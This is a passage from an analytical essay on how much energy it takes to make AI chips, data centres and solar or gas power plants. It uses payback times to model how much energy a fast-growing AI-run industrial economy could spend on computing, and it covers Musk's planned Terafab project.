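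The accounting method can matter even more. For the same energy use, running a TPU v6e causes 89% of its lifetime emissions on grid-average figures, about 75% if Google is credited for all the clean power it buys in a year, and about 82% if Google is credited only for clean power that matches its use hour by hour on the same grid. If nine-tenths of the electricity were clean on that hourly basis, running the chip would cause only about 40% of its lifetime emissions, again for the same energy use.

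If all the manufacturing emissions had come from electricity at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, making a v5p and its share of the host would take roughly 1,960 kWh. The v5p uses about 5,250 kWh a year, including overheads, so it would use as much energy as it took to make in 0.37 years. For the five TPUs, this time ranges from 0.37 to 0.54 years.

That probably overstates the electricity. In one scenario, Schneider and colleagues assume, based on an earlier TSMC report, that electricity causes half of the manufacturing emissions. Counting only that half gives payback times of 0.19 to 0.27 years. But the other half includes emissions from burning aircraft fuel and the coal and gas that heat smelters and chemical plants, as well as leaking gas, so the payback time for total energy is likely to be between this estimate and the previous one.

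### A dismantled A100

Falk and colleagues came closer to measuring energy directly. They dismantled an Nvidia A100, dissolved some of its packaging in hot sulphuric acid and measured the silicon inside with calipers. They also ground up most of the component groups to identify the elements in them. Then they used databases of industrial processes to estimate 16 kinds of environmental damage.

Making the card emits 128 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the processor and its memory account for more than 80% of that. The heatsink is almost pure copper and dominates the estimates of toxic pollution, but it causes less than 4% of the manufacturing emissions. This suggests that a chip company's energy use depends mostly on how much silicon it processes, and much less on the amount of metal around it.

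One of the 16 categories, the use of fossil resources, is a fair approximation to energy because it measures fuel, including uranium. Falk and colleagues assumed that the card runs at its full 400 watts for three years. In France, running it accounts for 98.5% of the fuel. Manufacture, delivery and disposal account for the other 1.5%, which is equivalent to about 17 days of running, close to the 16 days that Greenpeace's fabrication figures give for the same card.

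For the training of GPT-4 in Iowa, running accounts for 96.2% of the total, which implies that a card takes 43 days to use as much energy as went into making it. The category leaves out wind power, so it understates the energy of running a card wherever wind supplies part of the grid, as in Iowa. The French figure is the better guide because it counts the nuclear fuel that generates most of France's electricity.

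The same study shows that carbon emissions can be a poor guide to energy use. The A100's carbon payback time is about five months in France, where electricity is very clean, and about five weeks in Iowa, even though the card draws the same power in both places.

These figures cover only the card, not the rest of the server or the data centre's cooling. They also assume the card is always busy. An idle A100 draws about 85 watts, so a card that worked half the time would take around 65% longer to use as much energy as it took to make.

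### What the whole industry uses

W. and colleagues estimate that fabricating the main AI chips took 218 GWh of electricity in 2023 and 984 GWh in 2024. Memory accounted for over 60% of the 2024 figure. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how much electricity the same chips use when running.

The *Joule* commentary allows this comparison because it covers the same two years and largely the same chips. De Vries-Gao estimates that the accelerators Nvidia and AMD produced in 2023 and 2024 could draw 3.0 gigawatts in 2025, including cooling, or 26 TWh over a full year. Fabricating them took 1.2 TWh, which is less than 5% of that, or about 17 days of use.

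The estimate for running the chips rises to 46 TWh if it includes the complete servers. But Greenpeace's total leaves out the ordinary processors, memory and storage in those servers, so 26 TWh is the fairer comparison.

The two estimates aren't independent. Alex de Vries-Gao wrote both the *Joule* commentary and, under the name Alex de Vries, Greenpeace's appendix, and both rely on market analysts' guesses about how many chips TSMC can package. The appendix assumes that one packaging wafer is enough for 9 H100s, while the commentary assumes 29. But the commentary also assumes that there were fewer wafers and that Nvidia and AMD got a smaller share of them, so its estimate of the number of accelerators is only about 10% higher than the appendix's.

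Fabrication took a larger share of the energy in 2024, when most of the chips were new. If the 2023 chips ran all year and the 2024 chips ran for half the year on average, together they used about 14 TWh. Fabrication used 984 GWh, about 7% as much, even though the AI fleet grew several times larger that year.

W. and colleagues expect AI chipmaking to use between 11.6 and 37.2 TWh in 2030. The 170-fold increase they report from 2023 to the top of this range compares totals that cover different things. The 2030 figures, from a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey, include flash storage and far more memory, which the 2023 total leaves out. Flash storage alone makes up 8.2 TWh of the highest forecast.

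The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030. Even if AI used only half of that, the highest forecast for chipmaking, from Greenpeace, would equal about 8% of AI's electricity use. Greenpeace assumes that the electricity used per wafer stays constant until 2030. If it doubled, making the chips would still take less than a fifth as much electricity as running them.

### Why cloud companies report such large hardware footprints

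Renewable-electricity certificates partly explain why Gupta and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the computer architecture conference HPCA in 2021, found such large hardware footprints. According to Patterson's article for SIGARCH, Amazon covered 58% of its energy in 2023 with certificates bought separately from any electricity, and Microsoft covered 53%. Counting clean power purchases of all kinds reduced Amazon's reported emissions from 15.7 million tonnes to 2.8 million, and Microsoft's from 8.1 million to 0.4 million.

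Emissions from hardware don't shrink in the same way, so they make up most of the remaining emissions. Patterson quotes a colleague's advice that "energy is physics, but emissions is accounting".

The better argument for giving hardware a larger share is that a company's yearly report includes all of a new machine's manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase, rather than spreading them over the machine's lifetime. Schneider and colleagues found this effect at Google. Manufacturing causes about 25% of a TPU's lifetime emissions when they count Google's clean power purchases, but hardware suppliers caused about 32% of the company's total emissions in 2023. The company total also includes emissions unrelated to AI, such as those from consumer devices, but they consider timing the largest source of the difference.

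A v5p takes 1,960 kWh to make and 5,250 kWh a year to run. Making it therefore accounts for about 6% of the total energy over six years, but 27% in its first year. If an AI's chips were mostly new, making them would account for close to 27% of the energy used to make and run them that year.

### Whether more efficient chips raise the share for making them

According to Google's figures, its chips became about three times more efficient to run between the TPU v4i of 2020 and the v6e of 2024, but manufacturing's share stayed at around 11% because manufacturing emissions per operation fell by about the same factor. The electricity for a billion billion arithmetic operations fell from 2.53 to 0.86 kWh, and the manufacturing emissions for the same amount of work fell from 114 to 38 grams.

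In Google's more powerful line of AI chips, manufacturing emissions per operation fell faster than running emissions from the v4 to the v5p, so manufacturing's share of the total fell from about 10% to 9%.

The reason is that a more efficient chip usually does far more work, rather than simply drawing less power. The v6e draws almost twice as much power as the v4i, including its share of the host, and its manufacturing emissions are also almost twice as high, so the payback time stays about the same. Payback times for Nvidia's chips show no clear trend either, at 16 days for the A100, 12 for the H100 and 16 to 23 for the next generation.

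The payback time could still lengthen, because memory takes a lot of energy to make compared with the power it draws, and designers keep adding more of it. The host of the v6e has three times as much ordinary memory as the host of the v5e, which is the main reason its manufacturing emissions went up.

An AI that was short of electricity might also run its chips slowly, because a chip usually does more operations per kilowatt-hour at a lower voltage and speed. At half the power, a chip would take twice as long to use as much energy as it took to make. The AI would need more chips to do the same work, so it would spend more energy on manufacturing to save energy on running them. This would make sense only if chips were plentiful and power was scarce.

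### A range for the chip payback time

| Evidence | What it counts | Payback time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace, with power ratings from de Vries-Gao | Fab electricity for processor and memory, at rated power | 0.03–0.06 |
| Falk and colleagues | A whole A100 card, in fuel | 0.05–0.12 |
| Schneider and colleagues, half the carbon counted as electricity | TPU and host, at measured power | 0.19–0.27 |
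| Schneider and colleagues, all the carbon counted as electricity | TPU and host, at measured power | 0.37–0.54 |

A reasonable estimate is that making an AI chip takes as much energy as running it for 0.04 years, counting fabrication alone, to 0.5 years, counting the full server. A middle value is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The low end is almost certainly too low for an AI that has to supply its own materials, tools and servers. The high end is based on TPUs that draw much less power than Nvidia's accelerators, and it treats all emissions as if they came from electricity.

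Running servers for a year at 1 gigawatt takes 8.8 TWh. If making the servers takes as much energy as running them for 0.2 years, it takes about 1.8 TWh. The full range is 0.35 to 4.4 TWh.

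## The energy to build power plants and data centres

In a reasonably sunny place, a present-day solar farm takes six months to two years to generate as much energy as it took to build, whereas after only about ten weeks of running, a server has used as much energy as it took to make. A flimsy, short-lived solar plant might generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, but nobody has built one.

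### Two ways to count a solar farm's payback

Smith, Sekar and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems*, worked out the payback time of a typical large American solar farm for the US government's renewable energy laboratory. The standard formula is:

*payback time = energy to make, install and dispose of the farm ÷ (yearly electricity ÷ grid efficiency − yearly energy for upkeep)*

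Grid efficiency is the share of primary energy that the grid's power stations turn into electricity, about 35% in the United States. Dividing the farm's electricity by this share gives the energy in the fuel that power stations would have burned to generate the same amount, so both parts of the sum are in primary energy.

Suppose a farm took 180 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of primary energy to build and delivers 100 GWh of electricity a year. A grid that converts one-third of its fuel energy into electricity would need 300 GWh of fuel to produce the same yearly output, so the payback time is 0.6 years. If we count only the electricity the farm delivers, the payback time is 1.8 years.

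The right answer for an AI with its own solar-powered factories is somewhere in between. Suppose power stations burned 150 of the 180 GWh as fuel to supply factories with 50 GWh of electricity, and furnaces burned the other 30 GWh for heat. Solar-powered factories would need the same 50 GWh of electricity plus up to 30 GWh for electric furnaces, for a total of at most 80 GWh, or 0.8 years of the farm's output.

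The table gives three results from Smith and colleagues. The last column divides each result by the local grid efficiency. This counts every unit of primary energy as a unit of electricity that the farm would have to supply.

| Site and supply chain | Payback, primary energy (years) | Payback if only delivered electricity counts (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, low-carbon imported panels | 0.5 | 1.4 |
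| Fredonia, Kansas, average imported panels | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Seattle, high-carbon imported panels | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Differences in sunlight explain much of the range. Factory location matters less, since the energy needed per kilowatt of panels varies by only about a third between supply chains and disposal methods. When measured in primary energy, panels from low-carbon American factories seem to take more energy than panels from low-carbon Asian ones, because the American grid uses more nuclear power and nuclear plants are counted as using a lot of primary energy.

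*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), a survey from the German solar institute Fraunhofer ISE, puts the payback time at about a year, depending on location. The American farm does better partly because its panels turn to follow the sun. Payback times have fallen as manufacturers learned to use less silicon, from around 16 grams per watt of capacity in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024, according to an earlier edition of the report.

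Panels have also improved since the American study, which assumed that they turn 20.3% of sunlight into electricity. Commercial silicon panels now reach just under 25%, according to Philipps and Warmuth. If a square metre of panel still takes the same energy to make, this improvement alone would cut the energy payback time in Kansas from 0.6 years to about 0.5.

But Smith and colleagues didn't include batteries. To compute all night, an AI would also have to build storage and extra panels to charge it.

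### What the whole supply chain needs

Part 4 of Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American input-output tables for 2017 to include distant suppliers. Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment would have to run to produce enough of the industry's own output to replace itself, counting what its suppliers and their suppliers use. The calculation assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that factories run around the clock. Binder then repeats it for an economy that has replaced fossil fuels with solar electricity.

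| Industry | Payback with today's energy mix (years) | Payback on solar electricity (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.566 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Compute | 0.028 | 0.028 |

In the solar economy, electric power has by far the longest energy payback time of any industry, about twenty times that of machine tools. Binder's estimate of 1.6 years agrees reasonably well with the American solar study, which found a payback time for its Kansas farm of 0.6 years measured in primary energy and 1.9 years measured in delivered electricity.

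Some of the increase from 0.08 to 1.6 years comes from how energy is counted, not from solar power itself. Today, blast furnaces burn coal and trucks burn diesel, and neither fuel counts as electricity. In the solar version, both run on electricity, so the solar farms have to supply all the energy needed to build more solar farms.

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines the "compute" industry as data centres that sell computing. The 0.028 years in its row, or ten days, is how long data centres would have to run to do all the computing that goes into producing another set of data centres. Most of that computing would run AIs that stand in for human workers. The figure is close to the lowest estimates of the chip payback time, but it doesn't measure the energy that fabs use to make the chips.

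### Gas, nuclear and wind

The figure of 0.082 years for electric power today, about a month, is a rough guide to gas because fossil fuels dominate the present American grid. It understates how long a plant takes to generate the energy used to build it, because it leaves out fuel that factories burn directly. Even if that fuel tripled the total, the plants would generate that energy in three months.

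Gas plants take little energy to build because they don't have to collect energy from a wide area, but they soon burn more than that in fuel. A plant that delivers 1 gigawatt all year and turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity produces 8.8 TWh and burns 17.5 TWh of gas. Building it takes 0.7 TWh, going by Binder's figure of one month's output, and the plant burns that much gas every fifteen days.

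The AI would also have to keep drilling wells and laying pipelines. In Binder's model of today's economy, oil and gas extraction has a longer payback time than power plants. Half the fuel's energy leaves the power station as waste heat, so it isn't available for building or computing. Binder expects a fast-growing economy run on fossil fuels to emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before its reserves run out.

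Binder reports that published estimates of energy payback time for present-day energy sources, including wind and nuclear power, are around one year. The growth rates in Part 1 allow a rough check. An economy can't grow faster than its power supply can reproduce itself, so if it can grow at 0.57 per year on wind power, wind farms must generate the energy used to build them within 1/0.57 years, or about 1.8. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 2.1 years for nuclear power, 1.6 for solar without storage and 2.7 for solar with four-hour batteries, all at 2023 costs. The real times could be much shorter.

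A nuclear reactor delivers no power until it is finished, while a solar farm can start as soon as its first rows of panels are connected. Payback time doesn't account for this drawback of nuclear power. Suppose an AI doubled its power supply every year and used the energy to build a reactor an average of three years before start-up. That energy could have grown eightfold elsewhere by then, so the reactor in effect takes eight times as much energy to build. Binder chose solar for the fast design partly for this reason, and left out wind because there isn't enough of it for a much larger economy.

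### A solar plant that lasts one year

Binder tries to find the least energy needed to build a working solar power supply. This minimum depends on how many kilograms of material the system needs and how much energy it takes to produce each kilogram.

Better processes could save only a limited amount of energy per kilogram of the main metals. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum that thermodynamics allows, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Copper takes so much energy partly because miners crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. An AI would save a little energy by improving smelting and much more by using less metal.

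Most of a silicon panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors. An AI that doubled its solar farms every few months would have little use for such durability, because old panels would soon make up a tiny part of the fleet. Binder proposes replacing them with a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would unroll it over the ground, much as farmers lay plastic mulch, and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains a tandem cell, which has two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One captures visible light and the other infrared.

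A square metre of film takes about 4 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers about 40 watts averaged over day and night, so in 1.2 days it would deliver as much energy as it took to make. Most of the energy needed to build the full system goes into other parts, at least when the power has to travel 1,000 km.

| Part of the system | Energy per watt delivered (MJ) | Days of output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
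| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km line | 0.572 | 6.6 | 64% |
| Storage | 0.174 | 2.0 | 19% |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 | 100% |

The long-distance line, made of aluminium wire hung from steel towers, accounts for nearly 90% of the energy used to build the electrical equipment. Without the line, the whole system would take 4.3 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. If the line were 3,000 km long, this would take 28 days.

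The storage is iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let the metal rust as they discharge. Obtaining the ore takes almost no energy. The largest energy input in building the batteries is their first charge, part of which is never recovered. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material to store the same amount of energy.

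Storage saves energy on a 1,000 km transmission line. Without storage, the line must carry the full noon peak in power and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor, which raises the payback time to 12.3 days.

An AI could avoid most of this by putting its data centres beside the panels. It could also do without batteries, which would cut the payback time from 4.3 days to 1.7, but its chips would then sit idle every night. Making a server takes about as much energy as running it for ten weeks, so leaving it idle half the time would waste far more than the 2.6 days saved.

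Replacing the entire system every year would take only about 3% of its annual output, because the system would generate the energy needed to build it in 10.4 days. Replacing solar farms that last 25 years and take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build them would take about 6% of their output. If the design worked, it would save energy even for an AI that had stopped growing.

### Counting the factories

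The 10.4 days cover the energy used to make the panels, lines and batteries, but not the energy used to build the smelters and factories that produce them. How much this adds depends on the growth rate. A smelter that runs for years spreads the energy used to build it over a huge amount of metal. But if the number of smelters grows by 10% a day, the average smelter is only ten days old and has produced little metal so far.

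Binder estimates a break-even time for each kind of machine, which is how long the machine must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build and handles 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even in 16 days. A factory for silicon power electronics takes 151 days, and the machines that install everything in the field take 242 days.

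Multiplying each step's share of the 10.4 days by its machine's break-even time, then adding the results for all the steps, gives 154. The full payback time in days is then:

*payback time = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day*

Growth is fastest when all the output goes into building, which happens when the growth rate multiplied by the payback time equals 1. At that point, the growth rate is 0.054 per day, the payback time is 18.7 days and the doubling time is 13 days. The factories typically take two to three weeks to build, and those with the hottest furnaces take up to five weeks. Including these delays lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

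If an AI doubled its power supply only once a year, the factories would add less than a day to the payback time.

Binder also estimates that the doubling time would be about 32 days if factories were as heavy as today's. With delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the four designs Binder considered would take between about ten days and a month to double.

### What nobody has tested

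According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder has a doctorate in physics and works on pandemic preparedness. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 helped design the solar power system, and its successor, Opus 4.8, worked out the lightest factories that could make the parts, but this equipment exists only in calculations.

The riskiest assumption is about the panels. Binder assumes they turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, which is plausible, since perovskite tandem cells have reached 28% in the laboratory. But the film also has to survive a year of sun, rain and wind, and no manufacturer makes anything like it at scale.

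The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, while a year has nearly 9,000. If it failed, the AI could use simpler catalysts, but the batteries would then return about 50% of the energy put into them instead of 55%, so the AI would need somewhat more film and storage. This would be a much smaller problem than panels that fell apart after a month.

The design also needs an enormous robot workforce. At 40 watts per square metre, 1 gigawatt requires at least 25 square kilometres of film, and robots would have to lay it all again every year. They would also have to build transmission lines and factories in a week or two, with almost no waiting between jobs.

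Even so, the margin for error is large. If the real system took ten times as much energy to build as Binder calculates, it would generate that much energy in about 100 days, less than a fifth of the 1.6 years the solar economy would take with present methods. Binder treats ten days as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems right.

### Data-centre buildings, cooling and grid connections

Data-centre buildings take much less energy to build than power plants. Schneider and colleagues estimate the emissions from constructing Google's data centres at 218 kg for each v5p chip. At the same 450 grams per kilowatt-hour as before, that equals about 480 kWh of electricity, which the chip would use in about five weeks (0.09 years).

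This conversion is rough. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from limestone as well as from fuel, which pushes the estimate too high. Fuel burned directly for heat often emits less per kilowatt-hour than coal-heavy electricity, which pushes it too low. The chip payback times based on Google's figures already include the building, so adding it would count it twice.

The building seems more important when judged by cost than by emissions. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the building, cooling, power equipment and networking add roughly 60% to the price of the servers. In Google's figures, the building adds about 17% to 25% to the emissions from making everything else. The two estimates don't cover quite the same things, because Google's study leaves out network equipment.

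Binder's solar design gives an idea of how much energy it takes to make cooling equipment. Its batteries lose nearly half their input energy as heat, and making the steel coolers that remove this heat takes only about 0.2 days of the system's output. A data centre turns all its electricity into heat, so making similar coolers for it might take about half a day of output. Real chillers, pumps and pipes would take more energy to make, especially if they had to last for decades.

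A grid connection also takes little energy to build unless it is very long. In the same design, 100 km of transmission line adds about half a day. Today's sturdier lines would take more energy, and a data centre also needs transformers. Smith and colleagues found that inverters and transformers account for less than 8% of the energy a solar farm requires over its lifetime, which is under 18 days of output for the Kansas farm. A data centre should need less, because it draws fairly steady power, while a solar farm's equipment has to handle the midday peak.

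### The energy to build one gigawatt

Multiplying each payback time by the 8.8 TWh that 1 gigawatt delivers in a year puts all of these on the same scale.

| What the AI builds | Payback time | Energy to build 1 GW (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers, middle estimate | 0.2 years | 1.8 |
| Data-centre building, from Google's figures | 0.09 years | 0.8 |
| Solar farm in Kansas, Smith and colleagues | 0.6 years | 5.3 |
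| Solar power in an all-electric economy, Binder | 1.6 years | 13.7 |
| Mostly fossil-fuelled power plants, Binder, electricity only | 0.08 years | 0.7, plus fuel every year |
| One-year solar film with storage and 1,000 km line, Binder | 10.4 days | 0.25 |
| The same, with factories, at its fastest growth | 18.7 days | 0.45 |

With present-day solar farms, the power supply takes roughly three to eight times as much energy to build as the servers it runs. If an AI could use Binder's film instead, the servers would take about seven times as much energy to build as the power supply, or four times as much at the film's fastest growth.

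## How the speed of expansion changes the split

With present-day solar farms, an AI could spend about 91% of its energy on computing if it stayed the same size, 53% if it doubled every two years and 21% if it doubled every year. Building power plants accounts for most of the drop, while making chips never takes more than about a tenth of the energy. These figures come from our own simple model.

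### Deriving the formula

Let S be the total power that the AI's plants deliver, and R the part that runs and cools the chips. The rest goes into making chips and building power plants. The model assumes that chips and power plants grow at the same rate, and it uses five other quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| c | Chip payback time | 0.3 years |
| p | Power payback time | 1 year |
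| g | Growth rate | Varies |
| d_c | Replacement rate of chips | 0.2 per year (five-year life) |
| d_p | Replacement rate of power plants | 0.04 per year (25-year life) |

The chip payback time is slightly above the middle estimate of 0.2 years for servers, to allow for the data-centre building as well. The power payback time is between the 0.6 and 1.6 years that different counting methods give for solar farms.

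Each year the AI has to add enough chips to grow by g and to replace the fraction d_c that wears out. The new chips will draw (g + d_c) × R. Chips that draw 1 watt take c watt-years of energy to make, so chipmaking uses power at the rate c × (g + d_c) × R. By the same reasoning, building power plants uses p × (g + d_p) × S. The three uses add up to the total:

*S = R + c × (g + d_c) × R + p × (g + d_p) × S*

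Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives computing's share:

*R ÷ S = [1 − p × (g + d_p)] ÷ [1 + c × (g + d_c)]*

The top of the fraction is the energy left after building power plants. The bottom is the energy needed to run 1 watt of chips and make the new chips that go with it.

Suppose an AI has 1 gigawatt of power and doubles it every year, so that g is 0.69. It has to build 0.73 gigawatts of new plants a year, and each gigawatt takes a gigawatt-year of energy to build, so construction uses 730 megawatts. That leaves about 270 megawatts for making and running chips. For every watt that runs chips, the AI needs another 0.27 watts to make new ones, so about 210 megawatts go into computing and 56 into chipmaking.

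### The split at different growth rates

| Case | Running chips | Making chips | Building power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Doubling every four years | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| Doubling every two years | 53% | 9% | 39% |
| Doubling every year | 21% | 6% | 73% |
| Doubling every nine months | 3% | 1% | 96% |
| Doubling every year, with one-year panels and a 10-day power payback | 75% | 20% | 5% |

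(Rounding makes one row add up to 101%.)

Computing gets less than half of the energy once the AI doubles faster than about every 22 months. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres already grew slightly faster than that in 2025, rising 50%, which corresponds to doubling every 20 or 21 months. Today's AI companies don't notice the problem because they mostly buy power from existing plants. If they had to build solar farms to power both the data centres and the factories, computing would get about 47% of the output.

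As expansion speeds up, chipmaking's share of the energy rises at first and then falls. Faster growth means more new chips for each chip already running, but building power plants eventually takes so much energy that the AI can support fewer chips, new or old.

The last row uses Binder's design for a flimsy solar film. Building power plants takes only 5% of the energy, even though the AI replaces all of its panels every year, and chipmaking takes more. Faster growth increases chipmaking's share. At one doubling every three months, computing would get 47% of the energy and chipmaking 42%. At one doubling a month, chipmaking would take 54%, power plants 26% and computing 21%. So an AI could use most of its energy to make chips, but only if its power plants were far better than today's and its chip factories could double every month.

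Frequent upgrades reduce computing's share of energy much less than growth does. An AI of constant size that replaced its chips every year, instead of every five, would still spend 74% of its energy on computing. That share would fall below half only if it replaced them about every four months or more often.

### Which payback time matters more

Estimates of the chip payback time range from 0.04 to 0.5 years, but this twelvefold uncertainty matters less than a much smaller uncertainty about solar farms.

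| Assumptions | Computing's share at constant size | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 91% | 53% | 21% |
| Chip payback 0.04 years | 95% | 60% | 26% |
| Chip payback 0.5 years | 87% | 48% | 18% |
| Power payback 0.6 years | 92% | 66% | 44% |
| Power payback 1.6 years | 88% | 33% | Impossible |
| Power payback 10 days, one-year panels | 92% | 83% | 75% |

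With the solar film, the chip payback time matters more. At one doubling a year, computing's share ranges from 66% with the high chip payback time to 92% with the low one.

The chip payback time seems to be holding steady in newer chips, as it did in Google's earlier ones. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that between the v5p and Ironwood, a more recent TPU, running emissions per operation fell by a factor of about 3.7 and manufacturing emissions by about 3.8.

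Making batteries could greatly reduce the share of energy left for computing. *Can we afford storage?* (Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson, 2014) estimates how much electricity it takes to make them. By its figures, enough batteries to spread an average solar panel's output over a full day would add about 0.37 years to the panel's energy payback time. Starting from a payback time of one year, that would cut computing's share from 53% to 40% for an AI that doubled every two years. An AI that doubled every year would have almost nothing left for computing. The battery figures are more than a decade old, and manufacturers may use less energy now, but the energy needed to make batteries would still be significant for a solar-powered AI that computed at night.

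Wind does better where there is enough of it. Figures for onshore wind from Carbajales-Dale et al. imply a payback time of roughly 0.25 to 0.5 years, which would leave 50% to 64% of the energy for computing at one doubling a year, not counting any storage.

### Why the share falls to zero

Computing's share reaches zero when p × (g + d_p) equals 1, because all the energy from existing plants then goes into building new ones. If plants have a one-year payback time and last 25 years, this happens at a growth rate of 0.96 per year, or one doubling every eight or nine months. The chip payback time doesn't affect this limit, because no energy is left to make or run chips.

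Energy researchers knew about this limit long before anyone applied it to AI. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, called it the critical growth rate. They also identified a lower rate that yields the most net energy. An AI might prefer that rate, depending on what it wanted the energy for and when.

The solar industry has been close to the limit. Carbajales-Dale and his co-authors measured "fractional re-investment", the share of an industry's electricity that its own growth consumes (p × g in the formula). For wind in 2012, it was 5–10% onshore and 10–20% offshore. For solar, whose capacity was growing by about 60% a year, it ranged from 20% to 150% depending on the type of panel. A figure above 100% means making new panels took more electricity than all the existing ones produced.

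*Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) draws on 40 studies of silicon panels. In 1992, a panel took around five years to generate as much energy as was used to make it. At that rate, the industry could grow by only about 20% a year without using more energy than it produced, yet solar capacity grew by an average of 45% a year from 1975 to 2015. Louwen and colleagues calculate that the industry had probably made up the resulting energy deficit by about 2011, although the uncertainties allow any date from 1997 to 2018. They count the fuel that solar electricity replaces, which is more favourable to solar than counting the electricity alone.

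This is the best real example of construction crowding out everything else. It also shows that an industry can exceed the limit for years if other power stations supply the missing energy.

An AI could do the same while it was small. Suppose it had 10 gigawatts of solar farms and wanted to double them every six months. Building the new farms would take about 14 gigawatts, more than the old ones delivered. If the AI used all of its own power for chips and bought those 14 gigawatts from the grid, it would need only 0.4% of the world's electricity. Three years later, it would have 640 gigawatts and need more than 900 from the grid, or 28% of today's supply. Buying power from the grid could therefore get an AI through the first few doublings, but not many more.

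### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the energy used to build factories, which matters more the faster the AI grows. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder estimates a break-even time of about 235 days for today's semiconductor factories. If the rest of the server's supply chain were similar, growth of one doubling a year would raise the chip payback time from 0.3 to 0.43 years and lower computing's share of energy only from 21% to 19%.

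Factories and robots have a larger effect on how fast the AI can grow. In Binder's all-electric solar economy, electricity alone would allow a growth rate of 0.64 per year, or a doubling every 13 months. Including every other industry lowers the maximum to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months. On these numbers, an AI using present-day solar farms and factories couldn't double every year even if it did no computing beyond what its industry needed, so the main case is a little optimistic. With today's mix of fuels, Binder's maximum is 1.15 per year, and even free energy would raise it only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

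Delays also raise the effective energy needed to build solar farms, though by less than for a nuclear reactor. If an AI doubles every year, a three-month delay adds 19%. In general, a delay multiplies the payback time by *e* raised to the power of the growth rate times the delay. At one doubling a year, a three-month delay for both chips and power plants would cut computing's share from 21% to about 10%. A six-month delay would make that growth rate impossible.

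Improvements in solar manufacturing leave more energy for computing. Louwen and colleagues found that the energy needed to make a solar power system fell by 12–13% each time the world's installed capacity doubled. If that continued for three more doublings, a system that now takes a year to generate the energy used to make it would take about eight months. With capacity doubling every year, computing's share of the energy would then rise from 21% to 41%. Earlier researchers made the mistake of ignoring this trend. One analysis that Louwen and colleagues cite put the sustainable growth rate for single-crystal panels at around 7% a year because it treated the energy needed to make them as fixed. But the trend can't continue forever, since smelting metal and purifying silicon both require a minimum amount of energy.

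The formula also leaves out fuel. With a power payback time of one to three months, an AI that ran on gas and doubled every year could put 64% to 74% of its electricity into computing. But half of the fuel's energy is lost as heat, so computing would get only 32% to 37% of the energy in the fuel, even before counting wells and pipelines.

### Terafab, a planned terawatt of chips a year

One project aims at production on roughly the scale considered here. Tesla and SpaceX, both run by Elon Musk, want to build a complex in Texas called Terafab, where each year's output of AI chips would draw more than 1 terawatt in total. According to Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*, Musk puts current production at 20 gigawatts a year, 2% of that target.

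Fortune (2026) reported in March that Musk planned chips for 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing a year on Earth and a terawatt in space, without giving a timeline. The companies announced the first phase in August. *Everything’s bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that this phase would cost $16.8 billion and be built in Grimes County. The finished complex would make and package processors and memory on one site, with 100 million square feet of floor space, more than five times as much as the largest building today. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s giant Texas chip factory just got a $16.8 billion commitment* reports that total investment could reach $119 billion.

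The first phase of Terafab is expected to use a manufacturing process from Intel, according to *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* (Tom's Hardware). The companies haven't said when their demand will reach a terawatt a year. They have applied for tax relief and told Texas authorities that they would probably build elsewhere without it.

Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, reported in September that builders had poured concrete foundations for Terafab. In October, Musk confirmed talks with TSMC, according to DCD's *Elon Musk confirms TeraFab discussions between SpaceX and TSMC*. The first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027 but could sit idle for some time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. By November, the venture was seeking Japanese and Korean suppliers,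 but Hsiao (2026), in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*, reported that suppliers and analysts doubted the schedule and the demand. A terawatt a year is therefore a goal, and the factory hasn't produced any chips.

### The energy behind a terawatt

If Terafab did reach a terawatt of chips a year, and all the chips ran on Earth, each year's output would use 8,760 TWh a year running nonstop. The table compares this with the 28,600 TWh of electricity the world used in 2025.

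| Use of energy | Low (TWh) | Main case (TWh) | High (TWh) | Main case as a share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
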